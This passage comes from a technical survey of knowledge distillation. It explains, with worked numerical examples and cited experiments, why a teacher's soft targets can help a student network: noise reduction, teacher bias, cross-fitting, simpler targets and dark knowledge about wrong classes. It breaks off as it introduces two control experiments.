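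The gap disappears if the input determines the label, or if the student's loss is the same for every possible class. By this argument, the teacher's probabilities should give almost no benefit on photographs that clearly show a cat.

A less noisy loss does not necessarily produce a better student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that the variance result follows from a textbook law and leaves open why minimizing the less noisy loss should improve accuracy. Part of the answer is that training compares many possible students and keeps one with a low loss, so noise can make it keep the wrong one. Suppose student A outputs 0.7 for cat on blurred photographs like this one, and student B outputs 0.3. On five such photographs with labels drawn from the true probabilities, B has the lower loss whenever three or more labels are "dog", which happens 16% of the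 time. When the true probabilities themselves are the targets, A always has the lower loss.

Menon and colleagues generalized this with a known bound on how far a model's training loss can fall below its expected loss on new data. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the variance divided by N, so lower variance tightens the bound. But a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between the two losses, so experiments are also needed to support the argument.

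*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021), a revised version of the paper, reports several tests. The simplest used two overlapping Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions, for which a formula gives the true class probabilities. The students were linear classifiers trained on between 5 and 500 examples, with 100 trials at each size. Students trained on the true probabilities were clearly more accurate when examples were few, but students trained on labels caught up as the number grew. In another test, with 100 examples, the benefit was larger when the clouds were closer together, which makes the labels more random. Both trends match the formula for the gap, which shrinks as the number of examples N increases and grows with the randomness of the labels.

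However, this comparison favors soft targets. A linear classifier can represent these particular probabilities exactly, so in principle about ten of them are enough to solve for its ten weights. A real teacher's probabilities aren't exact, and few students could match them if they were.

### When the teacher is slightly off

Suppose a teacher always outputs 0.65 for cat on the blurred photograph, where the true probability is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. Averaging n hard labels from equally blurred photographs, with "cat" counted as 1 and "dog" as 0, gives an unbiased estimate with an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/n, or 0.21/n.

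| Estimate of the true probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 hard label | 0.21 |
| Average of 10 hard labels | 0.021 |
| Average of 84 hard labels | 0.0025 |
| Average of 1,000 hard labels | 0.00021 |
| Teacher that outputs 0.65 | 0.0025 |

The teacher is more accurate than the average of n labels until n reaches 84, where the two tie, and less accurate beyond that. A teacher that outputs 0.675 has half the bias and breaks even at 336 labels, four times as many. An overconfident teacher that outputs 0.99 is less accurate than the average of three labels. Adding labels averages out the noise of the draws, but the student's training does not average out the teacher's bias. Whether soft targets beat hard ones therefore depends on how much data the student has and how biased the teacher is.

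In practice a student seldom sees the same photograph 84 times, so n stands for the number of similar examples whose labels it effectively pools. The teacher's 0.65 also comes from pooled labels, so it can be more accurate than the student's own average only if the teacher had more examples or grouped them better.

Squared error also differs from accuracy. The teacher that outputs 0.65 still picks the right class, and the average of 84 labels almost always does too. A bias of 0.05 changes the chosen class only when the true probability is close to one half, for instance when it turns 0.52 into 0.47.

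The advantage also depends on giving the student the probabilities themselves. A language model used as a teacher often supplies one sampled answer per question instead, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) points out that this answer is a noisy draw. Sampling one class from the teacher that outputs 0.65 gives an expected squared error of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.0025 = 0.23, slightly worse than a single original label. Averaging k sampled answers divides the first term by k but leaves the 0.0025, which is the teacher's own squared error.

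Menon and colleagues proved a bound of the same shape for whole datasets. Let R̃ be the student's training loss on the teacher's outputs, R the expected loss under the true class probabilities, p_t the teacher's probabilities and p\* the true ones. Then for any fixed student,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(p_t(x)\cdot\ell(x)\big)+C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

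Here ℓ(x) is the list of the student's losses for each class and C is a constant. The variance term shrinks as the student gets more examples, but the term with C doesn't, because it depends only on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. That distance comes from the teacher's average error and from how much its outputs would change if it were trained on a different training set.

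Reducing one can increase the other. Menon and colleagues trained decision trees of depth 4 to 8 as teachers on 5,000 examples from a checkerboard pattern, and distilled each into a student tree of depth 4. Deeper teachers could fit the pattern more closely, but their outputs depended more on which examples they were trained on. The teacher of depth 6 had the lowest squared error, and its student had the highest AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

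### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Accuracy depends only on which class the teacher ranks first. Suppose the true probability that a blurred photograph shows a cat is 0.70. A teacher that outputs 0.99 for "cat" and one that outputs 0.72 both choose "cat", but their squared errors from the true probability are 0.0841 and 0.0004.

Menon and colleagues isolated this effect with the Gaussian clouds. They created teachers by distorting the true class probabilities by varying amounts, without moving any across 0.5, so every teacher had the same accuracy. At one extreme, a probability of 0.7 became about 0.95, and at the other it became almost exactly 0.5. The undistorted teacher produced the most accurate student, and students did worse as the distortion grew in either direction.

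Nobody knows the true class probabilities for real photographs, but average log-loss on held-out labels can be used to compare how close different teachers come to them. A teacher's expected log-loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the teacher's. The entropy is the same for every teacher, so a teacher with a lower expected log-loss has probabilities closer to the true ones.

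On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer ResNet. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their log-loss was lowest at 14 layers and then rose because the deeper networks became overconfident. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, since a deep teacher may also be harder for a small network to imitate. To check for that, Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with students of 14 and 20 layers and found the same general trend. The Gaussian cloud experiment doesn't have this problem, although its data are artificial.

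The argument also suggests that raising the temperature could help, because flattening an overconfident teacher's outputs may bring them closer to the true probabilities. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one at temperatures from 1 to 5, the teacher's squared error on the test labels was lowest at 2, while the student was most accurate at 3. The teacher's squared error was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to the best temperature. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose and that it sets no lower limit on the student's error.

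### Teachers that learned from the student's examples

The bound assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate examples, but in ordinary distillation they often learn from the same ones. If the teacher has memorized those examples, its soft targets have almost as much variance as the labels.

Ba and Caruana faced this problem on TIMIT, where they had no recordings beyond the teacher's training set. They warned that distillation works best on examples that the teacher has not overfitted, and they used a more accurate ensemble as the teacher to make up for some of the loss.

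Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* that more data does not always solve the problem. They constructed a classification task on which the student's error stays above a fixed level no matter how many examples there are. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training set, and overfitting can make these quite different from the teacher's outputs on new inputs. A teacher that predicts new examples well can therefore still give the student bad targets.

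Their remedy is cross-fitting, a technique from statistics:

1. Split the dataset into equal parts, for example five.
2. For each part, train a teacher on the other four, and use that teacher to compute the targets for the part left out.
3. Train one student on the whole dataset with these targets.

Cross-fitting prevents an example's own label from affecting its target. In the formula for the ten cat photographs, this amounts to setting a, the weight of a photograph's own label, to zero. On the constructed task, cross-fitting makes the student's error shrink toward zero as the data grow. But it requires training five teachers, each on four fifths of the data.

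Dao and colleagues tested cross-fitting with random forests on FICO, a credit dataset, where the teacher had 500 trees and tended to overfit. Cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10, they distilled ResNets with 14 to 56 layers into an 8-layer student, and cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers. Combined with a correction for biased teachers, it raised the student's accuracy by up to 1.5%. But to make the teachers overfit, they had turned off the usual random flipping and cropping of images, so the benefit may be smaller in a normal training run.

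The correction for bias adds some of the original label back to the target. If p̂ is the teacher's probability for a class, and y is 1 when the label names that class and 0 otherwise, the student's target for the class becomes log p̂ + γ(y − p̂). The labels are noisy but unbiased, so they can offset a teacher's consistent error. Setting γ to 1/p̂ removes most of the bias but can add a great deal of noise. If the teacher gave a class a probability of 0.01 and the label named that class, the correction would add 99 to a target of −4.6. Dao and colleagues therefore chose smaller values that balance bias against variance. On Adult, a census dataset, they restricted the teacher to shallow trees so that it underfitted, and some of the corrected students did better than their teachers. The correction also suggests a reason to keep an original-label term in the standard distillation loss.

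### Features that the student cannot see

Ba and Caruana's fourth reason, that labels may depend on features the model doesn't receive, is a special case of the variance argument. In the example of the radiologist who also reads patients' files, suppose 70% of patients whose scans look a certain way get the label "disease". For a student that receives only the scans, the label is a random draw that comes out "disease" with probability 0.7, and a good teacher that also receives only the scans outputs about 0.7.

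A teacher that also receives the files will be more accurate, but its targets can be noisier for this student. Suppose the files divide these patients into two groups. The probability of the disease label is 0.85 in the larger group, which has 80% of the patients, and 0.10 in the other, so the overall probability is still 0.7. The label's variance of 0.21 is the sum of 0.12 within the groups and 0.09 between them. A teacher that outputs 0.85 or 0.10 removes only the 0.12. The other 0.09 is still noise to the student, which can't tell which group a scan belongs to. The less informed teacher outputs 0.7 for all of these patients, which removes the full 0.21.

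Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. Their teacher gets every feature as input, and their student gets only some. Distillation removes the label variance that the full set of features doesn't explain, so it helps very little when those features nearly determine the label.

Extra features can still make a teacher more useful if they help it learn something the student can compute from its own inputs. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) studies teachers with privileged information, which is data available during training but not afterward, such as an oncologist's written report on a biopsy image. The paper simulates four cases with linear classifiers, 200 training examples and 50 features, and trains the distilled students only on the teacher's soft outputs. The table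 gives test accuracy in percent.

| What the teacher receives | Teacher | Student trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (labels are noisy) | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Only the three features that matter | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Noise-free copies of the student's features | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

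The distance from the boundary is a fixed combination of the student's own features, so the student could learn it without the noise in the labels. The noise-free copies resemble the patient files. The student can't recover these copies from its noisy inputs, and its two-point gain was not statistically significant. When the relevant features changed from one example to the next, a linear student could not represent the rule, however good its targets were.

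The result with three relevant features is hard to explain with the variance argument. In that simulation the features determine the label completely, so the true class probabilities are all 0 or 1, the same as the hard labels. A teacher that output these probabilities exactly would have added nothing, but the actual teacher's soft outputs, which reflected each example's distance from the boundary, added eight points. The experimenters had told the teacher, but not the student, which three of the 50 features to use. A target's usefulness therefore depends on more than its closeness to the true class probabilities.

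Lopez-Paz and colleagues also experimented with real images, training the teacher on MNIST digits at the full 28 × 28 pixels and the student on the same digits reduced to 7 × 7. With 300 or 500 training examples, distillation significantly improved the student's accuracy, and the benefit shrank as they added examples.

### Fifty-one answers per picture

People can also supply soft targets, so researchers can test the value of probabilities without a teacher network. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked more than 2,500 online workers to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per image, and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. For an image that 70% of people would call a cat, the share of "cat" among 51 answers has an expected squared error of about 0.004, not far from that of the teacher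 that outputs 0.65.

They trained networks of eight designs on these images, once with the original labels and once with the spread of human answers. On the 50,000 images that normally serve as the training set, average accuracy rose from 83.5% with the original labels to 84.5% with the human answers. On a harder set of less familiar images, in which ibexes were labeled as deer and zebras as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Every design did better with the human answers on every test set.

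The networks' probabilities improved more than their accuracy did. Cross-entropy on the test labels fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder set. Networks trained on human answers were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

One or two points of accuracy is a small gain from fifty times as many answers, but the comparison may understate what soft targets can do. The original CIFAR-10 label is meant to be the agreed class of the image, so it is less random than one worker's answer would be. We also don't know how close the human answers are to the true class probabilities. They show how often people confuse a tiny picture of a cat with one of a dog. Peterson and colleagues assume that this is a better estimate of P(y|x) than a single label, which is reasonable, but they don't test it directly.

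## Are a teacher's targets easier for a small student to fit?

A dataset with no wrong labels and no randomness can still be hard to learn from, as in Lopez-Paz and colleagues' simulation with three relevant features. Ba and Caruana suggest that a teacher replaces complicated targets with simpler ones, and this may happen in such cases.

The claim is that the teacher's function from inputs to outputs is simpler for this particular student than the original function from inputs to labels, and that the two have nearly the same decision boundary, where the most likely class changes. For example, the inputs might be numbers on a line, with label 1 for every x above zero and 0 for the rest. The correct function then jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A student that outputs σ(wx + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, can approach that jump only by making w ever larger. A teacher that outputs σ(2x) has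 the same decision boundary, since its output crosses one half at x = 0, and the student can match it exactly with w = 2 and b = 0.

A teacher can also simplify the boundary. If a few points near x = −3 correctly belonged to class 1, the student could not fit them without misclassifying others, and training on them would pull its boundary to the left. A teacher that ignored those points would add errors to the targets rather than remove them, but might still produce a better student.

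A teacher's targets can correct errors only if some of the original labels are wrong, and they can reduce noise only if the inputs don't fully determine the labels. To help by simplifying the function, they require only a student too weak to fit the original one, so the same targets should help a weak student more than a strong one.

### Students with four hidden units

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained very small students on a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The students had one hidden layer of four, six or eight units, and the teacher had 512 units. They also ran the experiment without the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. A 1 can look like a 7 and a 4 like a 9, and the digits in each pair belong to different classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

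| Digits | Hidden units | Hard labels | Soft targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 4 | 93.04 | 95.83 | 2.79 |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 6 | 96.84 | 97.26 | 0.42 |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 8 | 97.19 | 97.67 | 0.48 |
| All | 4 | 88.84 | 95.62 | 6.78 |
| All | 6 | 95.33 | 96.00 | 0.67 |
| All | 8 | 95.77 | 96.58 | 0.81 |

The four-unit student lost 4.20 points on the confusable digits with hard labels and only 0.21 with soft targets. Few MNIST labels are wrong or ambiguous, so the earlier explanations can explain little of this difference. The targets also can't show how the wrong classes compare, since there is only one wrong class. The gain was largest for the weakest student on the harder task, as the simplicity account predicts.

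Nearly all of that contrast comes from the four-unit students, though. With six units, the extra digits lowered accuracy by 1.51 points with hard labels and 1.26 with soft targets. The paper reports one accuracy per network and doesn't show how much it varies over repeated runs, and a network with four hidden units could easily lose a few points because of unlucky starting weights.

In another experiment, Mandal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and made the task harder by adding random noise to the pictures. Averaged over ten runs, soft targets helped more when the pictures were noisier. This is weaker evidence for the simplicity explanation, because noise also makes a picture's label less certain, and the variance argument predicts the same trend.

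### How wide does the student have to be?

Mandal and colleagues also proved how many hidden units are enough. Their student has one hidden layer of m units, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. After each step, the procedure pulls a unit's weights back if they have moved more than B/√m from their random starting values, where B is a chosen constant.

A number γ describes how difficult the dataset is. An infinitely wide version of the network, with a limit on its weights, can give every training example an output z with the correct sign and a size of at least γ. A small γ means some examples from different classes are very hard to tell apart. The idealized teacher is this infinitely wide network, and its soft targets are σ(z).

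Since z always has the correct sign, the teacher agrees with the correct label on every training example, so any advantage must come from something other than removing errors. The limit on the weights keeps z between −1 and 1, so the teacher never gives a class a probability above 0.73. If γ is 0.01, the probability it gives the correct class on the hardest example can be as low as 0.5025.

The theorems bound the share of training examples that the student misclassifies, averaged over the training steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these widths are enough to bring that share below ε:

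$$m_{\text{soft}}\sim\frac{1}{\gamma^2\epsilon},\qquad m_{\text{hard}}\sim\frac{1}{\gamma^4}$$

For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 100,000 units with soft targets and 100 million with hard labels. The soft-target width is smaller whenever γ² is below ε. On an easy dataset with γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the width is 40 units with soft targets and 16 with hard labels.

The gap comes from how far the hidden weights have to move. To match the soft targets, the student's outputs only have to reach z, and B = 1 is enough. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, and the proof uses B = (2/γ) ln(2/(ε ln 2)), about 670 in the example, to make the loss small. Hidden units that move far from their starting weights begin to respond to different inputs, which can destroy the features that separated the classes. In a wider network, each unit has to move less.

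These are upper bounds on the width needed, so they don't prove that hard-label training needs 100 million units. A narrower network might also work. Both widths are far larger than the handful of hidden units in the MNIST experiment. The earlier proof that Mandal and colleagues adapted had a hard-label bound of 1/γ⁸, and limiting how far the weights can move reduced it to 1/γ⁴.

The guarantee for soft targets requires on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε²) training steps, which is ten billion in the example, compared with 1/(γ²ε), or 100,000, for hard labels. A real teacher's probabilities are also likely to be more extreme than the idealized teacher's. If the teacher has trained for a long time on hard labels, many of its probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, and the student's weights will have to move far to match them unless a higher temperature flattens the targets.

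### A measure of how well targets suit a student

The same targets can be simple for one network and complicated for another. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a measure that depends on both the targets and the student. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two examples from the student's point of view. For a neural network, they use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and write each two-class target as Y = 2p − 1, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The supervision complexity is

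$$C = Y^{\top}K^{-1}Y$$

Two photographs are enough to show how it behaves. Let each have a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other.

| Targets for the two photographs | Supervision complexity |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 and −1 | 20 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 1.8 |

Opposite hard labels for two similar photographs are nineteen times as complex as matching ones. Targets of 0.3 and −0.3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, still put the photographs in different classes but have less than a tenth of the complexity of the opposite hard labels.

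Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that C limits the squared norm of the function a kernel-based student learns, which is roughly a measure of how sharply the function bends. They then bounded the student's error on new examples. With high probability,

$$\text{student error}\;\le\;\text{teacher error}+\text{margin loss}+\frac{2(\sqrt{C}+1)\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K)}}{s\,n}+\text{small term}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, tr(K) is the sum of each example's similarity to itself, and s is a margin that can be any positive number. The margin loss penalizes the student on training examples where it disagrees with the teacher or agrees by less than s.

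Raising the temperature lowers C, but it also shrinks the student's outputs, which increases the margin loss. The best temperature should therefore be intermediate and differ from student to student. A less accurate teacher can also be the better choice if its predictions are simple enough for the student to fit. But the bound includes the teacher's whole error, so it can't explain why some students outperform their teachers.

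Harutyunyan and colleagues measured supervision complexity for a widened LeNet, a simple early convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into two groups of fifty. At the start of the student's training, the fully trained teacher's predictions and the original labels were both about as complex as random labels. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that a teacher's targets are easier to fit. After adjusting for the smaller size of soft targets, they found that the teacher's predictions suited the student better than the labels did. Early in training, a partly trained teacher's predictions suited it better still.

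So they trained students on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the teacher saved at different points in its training. They call this online distillation, but progressive distillation is a clearer name. The student starts by imitating an early checkpoint, and the targets become more complex as it improves. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for students that learned only from a ResNet-56 teacher's outputs. The teacher reached 72.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.9% on the two-class version.

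| Student and task | Original labels | Final teacher, T = 1 | Final teacher, T = 4 | Checkpoints, T = 1 | Checkpoints, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 100 classes | 47.3 | 50.1 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-20, 100 classes | 67.7 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| LeNet, two classes | 71.5 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-20, two classes | 75.8 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |

On 100 classes, the LeNet gained up to 18.8 points and the ResNet-20 up to 3.9 from the same teacher. The simplicity account predicts this pattern, although the LeNet also had more room to improve. At a temperature of 4, checkpoints added 6.2 points for the LeNet and nothing for the ResNet-20, which could apparently fit the final teacher's targets from the start.

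Harutyunyan and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a student's accuracy and how often it agreed with the teacher on the training images. If simple targets helped only by being easier to fit, the students that agreed most often should have been the most accurate. Accuracy did rise with the similarity between the student's final kernel and the teacher's, so the best students had come to resemble the teacher in which images they treated as alike. It isn't clear why easier targets would cause this.

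### When only an unfinished teacher helps

On real images, an early checkpoint differs from a finished teacher in several ways. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an artificial task that removes most of these differences. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the product of the numbers in six fixed positions is positive or negative.

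This task, called sparse parity, is hard because no single position helps predict the label. Flipping any one of the six relevant numbers reverses the answer, so a learner that knows five of them can still only guess. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six positions out of 100.

The labels are always correct and the input determines them completely, so the true class probabilities are the hard labels themselves. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that true class probabilities therefore cannot explain a gain here. Every training step used new examples, so the networks had nothing to memorize. Progressive distillation used a temperature of 0.0001, which makes the teacher's outputs almost hard and rules out softness as the cause.

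Panigrahi and colleagues used a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and students with 100. The teacher made no visible progress for nearly ten million steps, and then its accuracy rose sharply between about 9.7 and 10.8 million. They trained each student for a million steps on a checkpoint from the beginning, middle or end of this rise, and then on the finished teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy only with the middle checkpoint.

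In the middle of the rise, the teacher's output is correlated with each of the six relevant positions separately, so the student can find them one by one. These correlations fade as the teacher finishes learning. For a simplified version with k relevant positions out of d, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that the student can identify the relevant positions from on the order of k² examples, times a logarithmic factor. Doing so from the labels alone takes at least on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples. With six relevant positions out of 100, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is 36 examples compared with ten billion. A finished teacher is little better than the labels, because any correlation left in its outputs is no larger than its remaining error. The proof assumes large batches of examples, but the experiments used one example at a time.

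These results suggest that a teacher's targets can be simpler in a different sense from Ba and Caruana's. The finished teacher computes the same function as the labels, so imitating it is as hard as learning from the labels. The helpful checkpoint computes a less accurate function that reveals which inputs matter, rather than a smoother function with the same decision boundary. Lopez-Paz and colleagues' teacher, which knew the three relevant features in advance, may have helped its student in much the same way.

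Panigrahi and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language, using models that fill in hidden words. On sentences generated by an artificial grammar, the best intermediate checkpoint came from the middle of a rapid fall in the teacher's loss. At that point the teacher relied most on the words next to the gap, and later it used distant ones more. A teacher trained on Wikipedia and books went through the same phases, and a student a third as wide predicted hidden words more accurately when it learned from successive checkpoints. Nobody can list the relevant inputs for a natural sentence as one can for sparse parity, so the evidence for the same mechanism here is mostly about timing.

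### Simpler targets or truer ones?

Partly trained teachers can also help for a reason unrelated to the student being weak. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) tracked a network's prediction for each training example throughout training. When an example had a misleading label, the prediction first moved toward the true class probabilities and only later turned toward the label. They call this a zig-zag path.

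The prediction for an example zig-zags because training steps on similar examples pull it toward the average of their labels, while steps on the example itself pull it toward its own label. Early in training, the network is wrong about nearly everything, so the many similar examples have more influence. Once it has fitted those, they have little effect, and the example's own label matters most. For the ten cat photographs, a, the weight of a photograph's own label, therefore starts low and rises toward 1.

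Ren and colleagues changed 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels to wrong classes and trained a ResNet18 on the result. At the early-stopping point, the network predicted the correct class for about 70% of the changed examples. By the end of training, it had memorized all the wrong labels. Its predictions also fluctuated from step to step, so a single checkpoint could give an unusually poor prediction for an example. A moving average of the predictions gave the correct class for more than 80% of the changed examples.

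The averaged predictions also made better targets when all the labels were original. In self-distillation with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.34% with the original labels, 95.39% with a fully trained teacher, 95.42% with a teacher stopped early and 95.63% with averaged predictions. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 77.64% with the original labels, 78.39% with the early-stopped teacher and 80.00% with averaged predictions.

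In these experiments, the student was as large as the teacher, so it had no special need for simple targets. The averaged targets also stayed the same throughout training, so a gradual increase in difficulty cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to targets closer to the true class probabilities. On artificial data with known probabilities, they trained networks on 200 sets of targets with varying amounts of noise. Networks tended to be more accurate when their targets were closer to the true probabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between distance and accuracy.

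On real images, the simplicity of a teacher's targets is hard to separate from their closeness to the truth. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that averaging a teacher's predictions over ten epochs, or passes through the data, slightly lowers their supervision complexity. Early checkpoints of their ResNet-56 were simpler than the finished network, but they had probably also memorized less. Either difference could therefore explain the LeNet's large gains. Training the LeNet on fixed, averaged targets would help to separate the two explanations, because Ren and colleagues' account doesn't depend on the targets getting harder during training.

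The best time to stop training the teacher also depends on how much data the student has. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) studies ways to condense a dataset into a few synthetic images per class. On a set of dog photographs, soft labels from a teacher's tenth epoch worked better than those from a fully trained teacher when there was one synthetic image per class. With 10 or 50 images per class, the fully trained teacher's labels were better. This may be because the complexity term in Harutyunyan and colleagues' bound usually shrinks as the number of examples grows, while the teacher's own error doesn't. A student with more data should therefore benefit more from an accurate teacher and less from a simple one.

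### Students without convolutions

Some students cannot fit a good teacher's function even when they are trained on its outputs. Urban and colleagues trained fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, to imitate their ensemble, which was 93.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. The best of these students had two hidden layers and 31.6 million parameters and reached 74.3%. A student with one hidden layer and the same number of parameters reached 70.2%. A student with one convolutional layer reached 84.5% with only a million parameters. Adding more fully connected layers did not help, as students with five hidden layers did slightly worse than those with two.

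Distillation probably helped the fully connected students. The best earlier result that Urban and colleagues cite for a network with one fully connected hidden layer was about 64% accuracy, although their own students also saw many more distorted copies of the images. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because they searched automatically for the best settings. Overfitting seems unlikely too. Dropout, which discourages overfitting by switching off random units during training, lowered the students' accuracy by several points in preliminary tests.

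On TIMIT, Ba and Caruana's largest shallow student, which had no convolutions, nearly matched a deep convolutional network. Its inputs were frequency measurements that engineers had designed for speech recognition. CIFAR-10's inputs are raw pixels, and the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. In preliminary experiments, networks without convolutions did poorly on CIFAR-10 at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave their CIFAR-10 students one convolutional layer.

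If a cat in an image moves a few pixels to the left, many of a fully connected student's inputs change, while a convolutional teacher's output stays about the same. The student's kernel gives the two pictures a low similarity, so targets that are smooth with respect to the teacher's kernel may be erratic with respect to the student's. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that if a kernel treats every pair of images as unrelated, the complexity term in their bound does not shrink toward zero, however many examples the student gets. Softer targets reduce that term, but they also reduce the student's margins.

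## What does the student learn from the probabilities of the wrong classes?

Dark knowledge is the teacher's comparison of the wrong classes, so it requires at least three classes. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a picture of a dog, for which an ensemble gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.1, "cow" one in a million and "car" one in a billion. The soft target shows that this dog looks somewhat like a cat, and that "cow" is a thousand times more likely than "car". At a temperature of 1, the last two probabilities are too small to affect the student's loss. At a temperature of 5, the four probabilities become 0.58, 0.37, 0.04 and 0.01, so mixing up cow and car increases the student's loss.

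A target like this indicates both which other classes the picture resembles and how hard it is to classify. A probability of 0.9 for "dog" suggests a harder picture than 0.999 would, whichever classes share the remainder. Resemblance can also differ between examples of one class, which a fixed table of similar classes would not capture. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that gets a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 for which the numbers are reversed.

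The ranking of the wrong classes may not depend much on the teacher's size. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared small and large teachers on several image datasets. The large teachers' probabilities for the wrong classes were closer to equal, but small and large teachers mostly gave the highest of those probabilities to the same classes. The comparison plots one random image per dataset, so it is only suggestive.

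### A student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues' most striking evidence for dark knowledge comes from an experiment on MNIST. They removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher had learned from all ten digits, so its soft targets for the remaining images still included a probability for 3.

The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognized 87% of the threes without having seen one in training. Most of the errors occurred because the training images included no threes, which left the bias for 3 (a constant the network adds to that class's logit) too low. Raising this bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by 33, cut the total to 109 errors. Only 14 of those were on threes, so the student now recognized 98.6% of the threes.

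In a more extreme test, the student trained only on 7s and 8s and got 47.3% of a test set containing all ten digits wrong. After Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, the error rate fell to 13.2%.

Hard labels could not have produced either result. If the training set has no 3s, the hard target for class 3 is 0 on every image. The gradient for that logit is q₃, the student's probability for 3, which is always positive, so every training step lowers the logit whatever the image. The student never learns what a 3 looks like, and raising the bias afterward would raise the score for 3 equally on every image. A student trained on hard labels for only 7s and 8s could get only those two digits right, which make up about a fifth of the test set.

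With soft targets, the gradient is (q₃ − p₃)/T, which can have either sign. An 8 or a 2 with a 3-like curve raises the logit for 3, and a plain vertical stroke lowers it. The student can apparently learn to recognize 3s from such fragments. The bias changes were chosen to suit the test set, which inflates the results a little, but changing a bias can't teach the network the shape of a 3.

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, ran a similar experiment on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with as few as one training image per class. When they removed a class's images but kept its probabilities in the targets for other images, the student's accuracy on that class fell only slightly. When they instead kept the class's images with their full soft targets but set its probability to zero in the targets for all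 other images, a student trained on one image per class never recognized the class.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the labels carry more information than the images. The second half of their test is less surprising than it sounds, because with one image per class, the best teacher was one they had stopped early in training, and its targets may only weakly indicate the right class. For one image of a German shepherd, the teacher gave its highest probability, 2%, to "bison".

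### Resemblance or difficulty?

Furlanello and colleagues asked whether their self-distilled students, which they called Born-Again Networks, needed the wrong-class probabilities. They split the gradient into a part for the true class and a part for all the others. At a temperature of 1, the true-class part is q − 1 with a hard label and q − p with a soft target, where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. A less confident teacher therefore pulls the student less strongly toward the label, much as a smaller weight on that example would. Distillation might then help only by giving difficult images less weight.

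Training on soft targets only loosely resembles weighting the hard labels. Suppose the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9. When the student gives it 0.6, the soft target's gradient is −0.3 and that of a hard label with a weight of 0.9 is −0.36, so both raise the student's probability. Once the student reaches 0.95, the weighted label's gradient is −0.045, which still raises the probability, but the soft target's is +0.05, which lowers it.

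They ran two controls:

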